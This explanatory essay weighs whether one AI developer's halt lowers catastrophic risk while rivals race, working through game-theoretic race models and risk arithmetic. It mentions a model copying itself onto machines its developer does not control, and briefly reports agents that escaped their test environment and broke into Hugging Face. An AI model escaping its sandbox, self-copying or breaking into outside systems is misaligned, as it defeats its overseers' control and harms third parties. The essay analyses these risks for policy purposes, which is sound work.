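# Does halting one advanced AI system reduce catastrophic risk while competitors continue?

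## What halting one AI system changes, and what it leaves unchanged

A developer or a government can halt an AI system by switching off the running model, ending its training, keeping it from the public, or closing the company that makes it. The purpose is to avoid a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI or harm on a comparable scale. In a survey described in a 2023 Time essay, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers thought that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would carry at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

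Several companies are building advanced AI at once, chiefly in the United States and China. A halt is unilateral if a single developer or country stops while at least one rival continues, and coordinated if all the leading rivals stop under an agreement or a common rule. Someone from the US Treasury gave reporters the usual objection to a unilateral halt: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This objection is about who ends up ahead, which is a separate question from whether the total risk of catastrophe across all developers falls. A halt can leave a country worse off and the world safer, or the reverse.

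### Four acts, two hazards

How much danger a halt removes depends on where the danger comes from. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources. A state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

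The economist Li Gan applies the pair to AI. State hazard, as defined by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each advance to a more capable model, since its makers cannot know beforehand how it will behave. It depends on how far capability moves, however fast or slowly. A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both into one formula:

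hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. When training stops, dF/dt is zero, so the second term drops out and only the first remains. A state hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.12)), unless safety research raises S in the meantime.

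Switching off a running model ends that model's state hazard, provided no copy runs elsewhere. In 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, the act would require large developers to be able to shut down inference (running a model to answer requests) or customer access in a crisis. Such a switch does not stop the training of a successor model, so it leaves the step hazard unchanged. It is also least effective in the case that worries people most, when a model has already copied itself onto machines its developer does not control.

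Stopping training, by contrast, removes the step hazard for as long as the stop lasts, but models already in use still carry their state hazard. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026, after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The effect of a pause also depends largely on how the lab uses the freed computing power. In Gan's scenario, a lab normally uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety research. One kind of pause gives all of the computing power to paying customers, and dedicated safety research falls to zero. Another moves the freed half to safety research, raising its share to 55 percent. Both would be reported as "stopping training", but only the second makes a serious effort to reduce the remaining hazard.

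A developer that withholds a release has already faced the step hazard of training. The state hazard is smaller than after a release because fewer people and systems interact with the model, but some remains because the model exists and staff may be using it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes technically deployable from the date when its developer rolls it out at scale, and treats the wait between them as a separate choice. He argues for waiting at this point because researchers can study the real system, which he expects to produce a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months. This is plausible, but he assumes it in his model and has no measurements to support it.

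In theory, closing the developer ends both hazards at their source. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes this, along with a public statement that the company does not know how to make its product safe. The essay concedes that a closed company can do no more safety research, and suggests as a fallback that the company spend its whole budget on safety work and global coordination until the money runs out. That fallback amounts to stopping training while the company stays open. A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong raised a harder problem, which is that another firm could take the company over, or hire its staff and acquire its intellectual property, and a government could nationalise it. If someone else ends up with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, both hazards remain.

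### What rivals do next

Customers who lose one model will mostly buy another. The rival then has more revenue and more copies in use, so some of the state hazard that the halt removed returns through the rival's model. Engineers also change jobs and take what they know with them. One way a pause can go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that the work continues elsewhere, with less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

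The effect on a rival's speed is harder to predict. A follower may accelerate because the lead is now within reach. But part of a follower's progress, which Gan calls diffusion, usually comes from the leader's knowledge rather than its own research. When the leader halts, this source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes longer to catch up than the original lead would suggest. A halt might also alarm rivals. The case for closing a company relies heavily on this possibility: governments and competitors would find it difficult to ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut itself down over extinction risk.

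*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formal estimate that falls between these possibilities. In its model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab weighs only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. When one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule binding every lab. The numbers are illustrative, and the model's lab slows down without stopping. Still, the result counts against the assumption that rivals must speed up.

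### Two invented examples

Simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on these reactions. All the figures in this part are invented.

Suppose three labs each carry an independent 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the total risk is 27.1 percent. Halting one lab lowers the total to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, if the risk at the other two stays the same. If both react in ways that raise their individual risk to about 14.6 percent, the total returns to 27.1 percent and the halt has no net benefit. If only one reacts, its risk has to reach 19 percent to cancel the benefit. Smaller increases leave the total risk lower than it was before the halt.

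In the second example, only the winner's system matters. A careful lab has a 60 percent chance of winning the race, and its system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A careless lab has a 40 percent chance, and its system would carry a 30 percent risk. Total risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 percent. If the careful lab halts, the careless lab is certain to win and the risk rises to 30 percent. The halt would reduce total risk only if the careless lab, no longer facing a competitor, took enough extra care to bring its own risk below 18 percent. If the careless lab halted instead, the risk would fall to 10 percent.

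The first example favours halting and the second counts against it because they assume different sources of danger. In the first, every programme is dangerous whether or not it wins, so removing one lowers the total risk. In the second, only the first system to arrive is dangerous, so a careful lab lowers the risk by arriving before a careless one. The presence of a careless lab does not explain the difference. If the second example's two labs are each dangerous whether or not they win, total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37 percent, and the careful lab's halt lowers it by 7 points to 30 percent. The same halt raises total risk by 12 points if only the winner is dangerous.

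Gan includes a version of each assumption in his model of two countries. Under independent closure, each programme keeps generating hazard until it is complete. Under first-arrival closure, all danger ends when the first programme finishes. His version of first-arrival closure is milder than the invented example, because both programmes are dangerous until that moment. Gan states that first-arrival closure is an assumption, not a result. It holds only if something makes the loser's programme harmless, such as a defensive intervention by the winner.

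On the invented figures, the careful lab's halt raises expected risk for anyone who thinks the winner-only assumption is more than about 37 percent likely to be true (7 ÷ 19). That threshold is fairly low, which helps explain why people who agree about how dangerous AI is can disagree about stopping. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for the other assumption, since OpenAI's agents did damage before any lab had won the race. But the damage was far short of a catastrophe, so the break-in can't settle where the largest dangers lie.

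### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Whether a rival carries on depends partly on what it wants, and two games from game theory dominate the discussion. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. Gan gives these illustrative payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower halts | Follower races |
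|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower halts, the leader gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by halting. If the follower races, the leader gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by halting. The follower faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with 1.0.

Each payoff combines the value of surviving, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. Gan assumes a catastrophe probability of 10 percent if neither side races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. He notes that the values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence. If the follower races, a leader that halts cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent but also lowers its own payoff from 1.0 to 0.6. Halting can therefore reduce risk and still be irrational for the leader.

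In a trust game each side prefers to halt if the other halts, and to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a US race to superintelligence, uses these payoffs:

| | Follower halts | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual halting is now stable, because a side that left it would drop from 10 to 2. Mutual racing is also stable. The obstacle to halting is fear of being the only one to stop, but with these payoffs, halting is the better choice for a side that sees a better than one-in-nine chance that the other will halt. This is the basis for the paper's argument that inspection of an agreement could work even if it were far from perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice even for a side that is certain the other will halt.

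The two games differ less than the dispute over them suggests. If the probability of catastrophe when one side races alone rises from 20 percent to anything between 34 and 40 percent, and the rest of Gan's payoff formula stays the same, racing alone is worth less than the 2.5 from a mutual halt. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust game. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar in a model of two states, where there is more room for a stable mutual pause the more costly a loss of control looks relative to the prize for winning. It also finds a case that neither table shows, in which the leader prefers to halt and the follower prefers to race.

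### Three outcomes

Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes a hypothetical developer called Magma, whose plan has three possible end points: AI takes over AI development and safety work from Magma's human staff, frontier developers agree on a long pause, or Magma lets a rival overtake it. If a rival overtakes Magma, the danger to the world remains unresolved because it then depends on that rival. The outcomes that matter after a unilateral halt are that someone solves alignment in time, that catastrophe happens anyway, or that other developers join a coordinated halt.

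Alignment means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. A halt can lead to alignment only if someone uses the extra months to develop working methods before a rival's system becomes dangerous, and the rival then uses them. If the halted company keeps the methods to itself, they protect only the systems it has already stopped. Nobody knows how many months would be enough because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

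The halted developer can still cause a catastrophe through an escaped copy or older models left in service. Catastrophe can also come when the halt ends. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so development could resume with a sudden leap. A rival can also cause a catastrophe, either because it was always the more dangerous of the two developers or because the halt made it so.

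A coordinated halt requires rivals to stop too, before the follower catches up and has a lead of its own to protect. In a trust game, a conditional promise ("we stay stopped if you stop") backed by inspection may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement must also deter secret racing by ensuring that it is detected early enough for the other side to respond. *A frontier AI company should shut down* says one company's closure would probably not bring all this about by itself, but recommends it as having better odds than racing while doing a little safety research. Even if every rival joins the halt, existing models remain in use, with their state hazard, and the step hazard returns when training resumes.

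## One-shot race models: when one side gains by stopping alone

One-shot race models calculate each side's payoffs from assumptions about who is ahead, what winning is worth and how bad a catastrophe would be, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game the modeler chooses the payoffs directly. "One-shot" means that each side chooses once, at the start. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own.

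### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that most later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

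If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. More teams raise the risk because each has less to lose by cutting safety. Cutting safety makes a team's own AI more dangerous, but that only matters in the races the team would have won anyway, and with more rivals there are fewer of those.

Information raises the risk as well. The figures below are arithmetic from the paper's formulas, with e = 1 and μ = 2:

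| Number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to set its safety level for an average race, while a team that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the top team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so with e = 1, a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster.

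Both results have exceptions. If enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk slightly, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

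The paper's formulas can be used to calculate what happens when a team withdraws, though the paper doesn't consider this case. With three teams that know each other's capabilities, the average risk is 53 percent. It stays at 53 percent if the leader withdraws, because the next two teams are on average just as close to each other as the top two were. It also stays the same if the last team withdraws. The risk falls only if the middle team withdraws, to 19 percent, because the leader then has a larger lead and can be more careful.

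Halting helps much more when there are only two teams. If either withdraws, the other has no competitor, so it slows down and takes full precautions, and the risk falls from 42 percent to zero. A unilateral halt therefore works here even though only the winner's system is dangerous. This result relies on the generous assumptions that the remaining team knows it is alone and that any team willing to go slowly can achieve perfect safety.

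### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not been through peer review, keep the idea that caution costs speed. But they give two states only two options, racing and halting, and they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. Four quantities describe the contest:

- The capability gap Δ measures how far the leader is ahead. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
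- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work). A safe win is worth 1, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, the side that is ahead almost always wins.

In the model, a side that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins (a safety level of 0.85), while a side that halts has no chance of causing one (a safety level of 1). The paper bases the 15 percent on expert surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 percent or more. Those surveys didn't compare racing states with halting ones, so the difference between 15 percent and zero is an assumption.

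If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one races while the other halts, the racer gets a boost equal to 0.15 of extra capability. A safe win pays 1, a safe loss pays 1 − W, and a catastrophe pays −C to both sides. Comparing the expected payoffs gives each side two thresholds. It prefers to halt when its rival halts if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1

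and it prefers to halt when its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1

Here s is 0.85, B is (1 − s)/σ, and L is that side's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. A side that is likely to lose gains more from extra speed, so it needs a higher C before it will halt.

The paper plots these thresholds on graphs. The values below are calculated from its formulas for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. At a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both sides make the same choice.

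| Lowest C at which a side halts | Parity (Δ = 0) | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower halts | 1.6 | any C |
| Leader, if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader halts | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower, if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

At parity, both sides race if C is below about 1.6 (the paper's "Preemption" world). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust game ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each side halts whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). So an equal rival gains by halting alone only if a catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as winning is good.

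The gap changes this a great deal. At a gap of 0.2, both sides still race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader halts and the follower races, an outcome called Subversion in the paper. Above 3.6, the leader halts whatever the follower does, and the follower, knowing this, prefers to halt too, so a unilateral halt becomes mutual without a treaty. With these settings, the trust game disappears once the gap passes about 0.13, because a leader that far ahead no longer needs reassurance that the follower will halt.

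A smaller prize makes both sides more willing to stop. With W at 0.7, two equal rivals will join a halt once C reaches about 0.8 and halt alone once it reaches about 5.9. If σ is doubled to 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. A higher σ makes the result more random and extra speed less decisive. The paper instead explains the effect of σ by arguing that states race less when they doubt that superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always builds it.

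Suppose racing carries a 30 percent risk instead of 15. Equal rivals then join a halt once C reaches about 0.6, but neither halts alone until C reaches about 21. Racing is dangerous in this model only because the racer skips safety work, and skipping more of it also makes the racer faster. A side that halts alone is therefore more likely to lose when its rival is more reckless.

Nobody has measured Δ, W, C or σ, and the paper doesn't estimate them. It argues that governments' perception of C is rising, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the founding of AI safety institutes in several countries. This is decent evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence about C, which compares a catastrophe with the value of winning, because a government can become both more afraid of AI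 and more eager to have it.

### What the halt does to the risk

These thresholds concern only a state's own interest, but the same formulas also show what a halt does to total risk.

If both sides race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, whoever wins. If the leader halts when it is ahead by 0.2, the follower's boost cuts the leader's effective lead to 0.05, but the leader still wins 62 percent of the time, and does so safely. The follower wins the other 38 percent of the time with a 15 percent risk, so total risk falls to about 5.7 percent. If the two sides are level when one halts, the halted side wins only 18 percent of the time and total risk falls to 12.3 percent. If the follower halts instead at the 0.2 gap, total risk falls only to 14.6 percent.

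Most of this benefit arises because the halted leader in the model keeps working at maximum safety and often still finishes first. A company that ends its training runs, or closes, cannot win. If the leader really stops and the follower is certain to win, total risk stays at 15 percent.

The leader's incentive also disappears. With W = 1, a leader that really stops has an expected payoff of −0.15C, compared with 0.75 − 0.15C if it races (0.75 is its 88 percent chance of winning times the 85 percent chance that its win is safe). The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so racing is better by 0.75 whatever the value of C. The low threshold of 1.35 therefore applies to a leader that slows down to be careful and has little bearing on one that stops.

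### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes this cancellation the centre of a model of AGI deployment. The first side to deploy pays a cost I and takes most of the value V, leaving a share S to the other. With probability π the system is aligned. Otherwise both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

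follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each side compares the payoff from being first with the payoff from being second. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a side deploys as soon as V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π]. But deployment is worthwhile in its own right only when the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to exceed [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

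Suppose, for illustration, that I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.85. Each side will deploy once V passes about 1.2, whatever the value of D. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 2.9 if D is 10, and above 18.8 if D is 100. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of V in which each side deploys at an expected loss, without delaying deployment. At V = 5 and D = 100, deploying first has an expected value of about −11.8 and letting the rival deploy has one of −15, so each side prefers to go first.

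If neither side deployed, each would get zero, which is better than either outcome being compared, but the comparison leaves that option out. Tan defends the omission on the grounds that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is a given. The comparison also assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment with the same π, even though elsewhere in the model π rises with time spent on safety research. By the model's own terms, a halt that delayed the first deployment by a year would make that deployment safer, but the calculation leaves out this benefit.

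A side that thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first. D comes back into the comparison as D × (own π − rival's π), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. By the same formula, a side that thinks its rival is more careful would have a reason to stand aside.

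The model does allow a halt if monitoring reliably shows that the follower can't deploy for a long time. The leader can then ignore the race and wait until deployment is worthwhile. But if the follower gets close, or learns that the leader is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes full precautions once its lead is known to be large enough.

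Tan also looks for payoff changes that would remove the suicide region. A penalty on only the side that deploys an uncertified system would not cancel out, but it would have to equal 2D, and Tan accepts that no company or state could post that much as collateral. Another possibility is to share the prize. In the invented example with D = 100, the follower would need about 48 percent of the value before the race became as slow as it should be.

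### Why the models disagree

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a large enough C leads states to halt, while Tan concludes that no D is large enough. A simpler model from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, helps explain the difference. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. Two countries at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

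Accelerating is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating also brings on the cost c, so a country holds back if c is more than 2. If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c regardless, so holding back gives up the gain of 2 without avoiding c, however large c is.

Tan examines only the case in which the rival goes ahead, where the catastrophe cancels out in the RAND model too. Abraham and colleagues also examine the case in which the rival holds back, where it doesn't cancel out, so they find that mutual restraint can be stable and Tan doesn't. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result even when the rival races, because their halted side can still win and so prevent the rival's dangerous system. In these models, whether a side gains by halting alone depends on whether its halt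 changes the chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't, a worse catastrophe doesn't change the decision.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in which countries earn interim returns until AGI arrives. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, those returns dominate, and a mutual baseline pace is stable only if it earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. A year's profits can therefore outweigh a low risk of catastrophe that year in a country's decision to accelerate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also at RAND, adds cumulative existential and systemic risks to a series of games and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

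*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, applies similar reasoning to a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence. It responds to a claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. The argument for that claim is that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. In the post's model, a side that builds alone is certain to win, and a mutual halt becomes stable once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + |D|), where W is here the value of winning and D the value of doom. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objects that someone who expects to control the whole future might value winning as highly as they fear doom,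 which would push the threshold back towards 50 percent.

Halting alone never benefits a side in that model either, unless doom is certain, because again only the winner's system matters. In the discussion below the post, the author notes that dropping this assumption can make a pause the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose, in the earlier example, that both racing sides eventually complete a superintelligence, each with an independent 15 percent risk. Total risk is then 27.75 percent, but it falls to 15 percent if the leader really stops. The leader gains by stopping alone if C is at least about 2.8 at parity, or about 5.0 at a gap of 0.2.

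These thresholds rise with the lead, whereas the leader's thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model fall. A leader that only slows down loses little because it will probably win anyway, but one that stops gives up the win, which is a bigger loss the further ahead it is. The argument that the front-runner is best placed to halt therefore applies only to slowing down.

### The case for a trust game

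*The Manhattan Trap* derives the trust game from two assumptions held by people who want to race. They expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and expect governments to understand this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating.

A weapon that could disable a nuclear deterrent would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat the militaries of great powers would also threaten its own country's survival if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own government. Each of these dangers makes winning the race less attractive, even against a rival that has halted. If the dangers are serious enough, a state that believes its rival has stopped would rather stop too.

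The paper also gives an example in which a rational state races anyway. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese success no better than a loss of control. So it builds. Halting may still be better for the rest of the world. If China's system would also carry a 10 percent risk of loss of control, an American halt cuts the overall risk from 10 percent to 2, since China has only a 20 percent chance of building. The United States would be rejecting that reduction because it fears defeat as much as extinction.

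On the same figures the United States would halt if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, which is why the paper places so much weight on reassurance. (The payoff table printed in the paper has its two mixed outcomes the wrong way round. As printed, halting would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no problem of trust to solve. The text describes the trust game correctly.)

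The argument that the dangers are large enough is qualitative, and the table's values are only illustrative. The Roussel model gives a rough idea of how much trust would be needed. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should halt if it thinks its rival's chance of halting is above 79 percent when C is 2, above 31 percent when C is 4, and above 3 percent when C is 8. Imperfect inspection could be enough when C is near 8, but a state doesn't gain by stopping alone at any of these values.

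## Models over time: the leading country halts while a follower advances

One-shot models don't represent time, so they can't show how long a leader can stop before it loses its lead, or how much safer a year of safety research would make its next system. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower month by month. The paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output himself.

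### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The model covers a "takeoff period". It starts with an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates the software engineering behind AI research, and ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The leader divides its computing power (compute) between customers, capability research and safety research. Its capability grows at the rate

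dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is total compute, which doubles every six months; x is the share used for capability research; and φ(F) is how productive that research is. φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models speed up building their successors. At full speed, half of all compute goes to capability research. Progress accelerates, so the leader needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to finish.

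Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)]

where s is the share of compute spent on safety research, normally 5 percent. At that share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard and a year removes about 64 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. It includes, for example, what a lab learns from studying models already in use. Safety knowledge reduces state hazard and step hazard through the formula given earlier. What researchers learn on an early model protects all later models in full, which is a generous assumption.

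The follower starts six months behind and advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The last term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap each month (10.6 percent in the baseline). The follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed for the same capability and date, and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's usual rate. The follower doesn't respond to what the leader does, except that it has less to copy when the leader stops. The model therefore doesn't cover cases where a halt alarms or encourages the follower.

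Gan takes his main targets from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the follower needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. These figures are the group's judgments, and nobody has measured them.

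The 75 percent figure is relatively high. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites median estimates of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers, and a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100. The absolute risks below are best read as results from one pessimistic scenario. The comparisons between policies are more informative, though they also depend on the inputs.

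### Why a six-month lead can allow a twelve-month halt

Suppose the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, and the capability gap is G₀ when the leader stops. From then on the gap G shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG

The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting it to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was covering a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

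T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead allows a six-month halt before the follower catches up. If u is 3.9, so that about four fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader, the ratio is 2 and the same lead allows twelve months. After six months, when a follower moving at constant speed would have caught up, 31 percent of the gap remains and the follower has slowed to 45 percent of its original speed. When it catches up at twelve months, it is advancing only through its own research, at about a fifth of its original speed.

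Gan's result isn't independent evidence for twelve months, because Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about that long and works backwards to the share of the follower's initial progress that must come from diffusion. In the full model, that share is 81 percent. If the true share is lower, the halt has to be shorter. At 61 percent the follower catches up in 9.1 months, and at 41 percent in 7.6. A follower that had the leader's compute and used no diffusion would need 4.4 months.

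Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States are open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs about six to seven months behind, and says they would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely. They can follow by training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation, or by copying efficiency gains that American labs have already proven. The article concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

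That supports Gan's mechanism but probably not his figure of 81 percent. A follower that dependent would fall behind by seven months after only about nine months on its own, so if ChinaTalk's estimate reflects several years of following, the dependence is weaker. The size of the lead is also disputed. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, puts it at two to three months. Even with Gan's level of diffusion, a lead of two and a half months would allow a halt of only about five months.

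A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. It has to move at least as fast as the follower's own research, which takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute in the calibration. If the leader halves diffusion through better security, the longest halt that keeps its lead rises from 12 months to about 15.

### What a twelve-month halt does to the risk

The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe under first-arrival closure, where the first country to finish ends all danger, and under independent closure, where it doesn't.

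| Leader's policy | First-arrival closure | Part caused by the follower | Independent closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Halt for 12 months, freed compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Halt for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability, 25% on safety | 67% | 64 points | 67% |
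| Monthly ceiling on the leader's risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

Most of the fall from 80 to 29 percent comes from the leader moving the compute it frees to safety research, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. A year at that rate cuts every later hazard on the leader's side by 89 percent. The leader then loses some of this gain because its compute has quadrupled during the halt. It finishes the takeoff period about 11 months after restarting instead of 18, so it has less time to learn.

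If customers get all of the compute, safety knowledge grows at only half the usual rate during the halt, and a year of this pause cuts later hazards by 40 percent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's customer pause starts in month 10 and loses the lead, while the safety pause starts in month 0 and barely keeps it. The timing makes little difference to the comparison. If the customer pause also starts in month 0, Gan's equations give about 74 percent. So most of the benefit comes from the safety work, and stopping capability research is mainly a way to free compute for it.

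The 29 percent figure also depends on the leader restarting on time. The follower catches up just as the twelve months end, so a leader that halts for slightly longer loses its lead. Another favourable assumption in Gan's model is that the leader's compute keeps doubling every six months whether or not it halts. A company that has stopped improving its product would probably find it harder to raise money for chips.

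A lower starting risk does not change the ranking. If the leader's full-speed takeoff alone carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the race between the two countries would carry a 28 percent chance. Reducing the hazards in the same proportion would bring the risk after the safety halt to about 7 percent.

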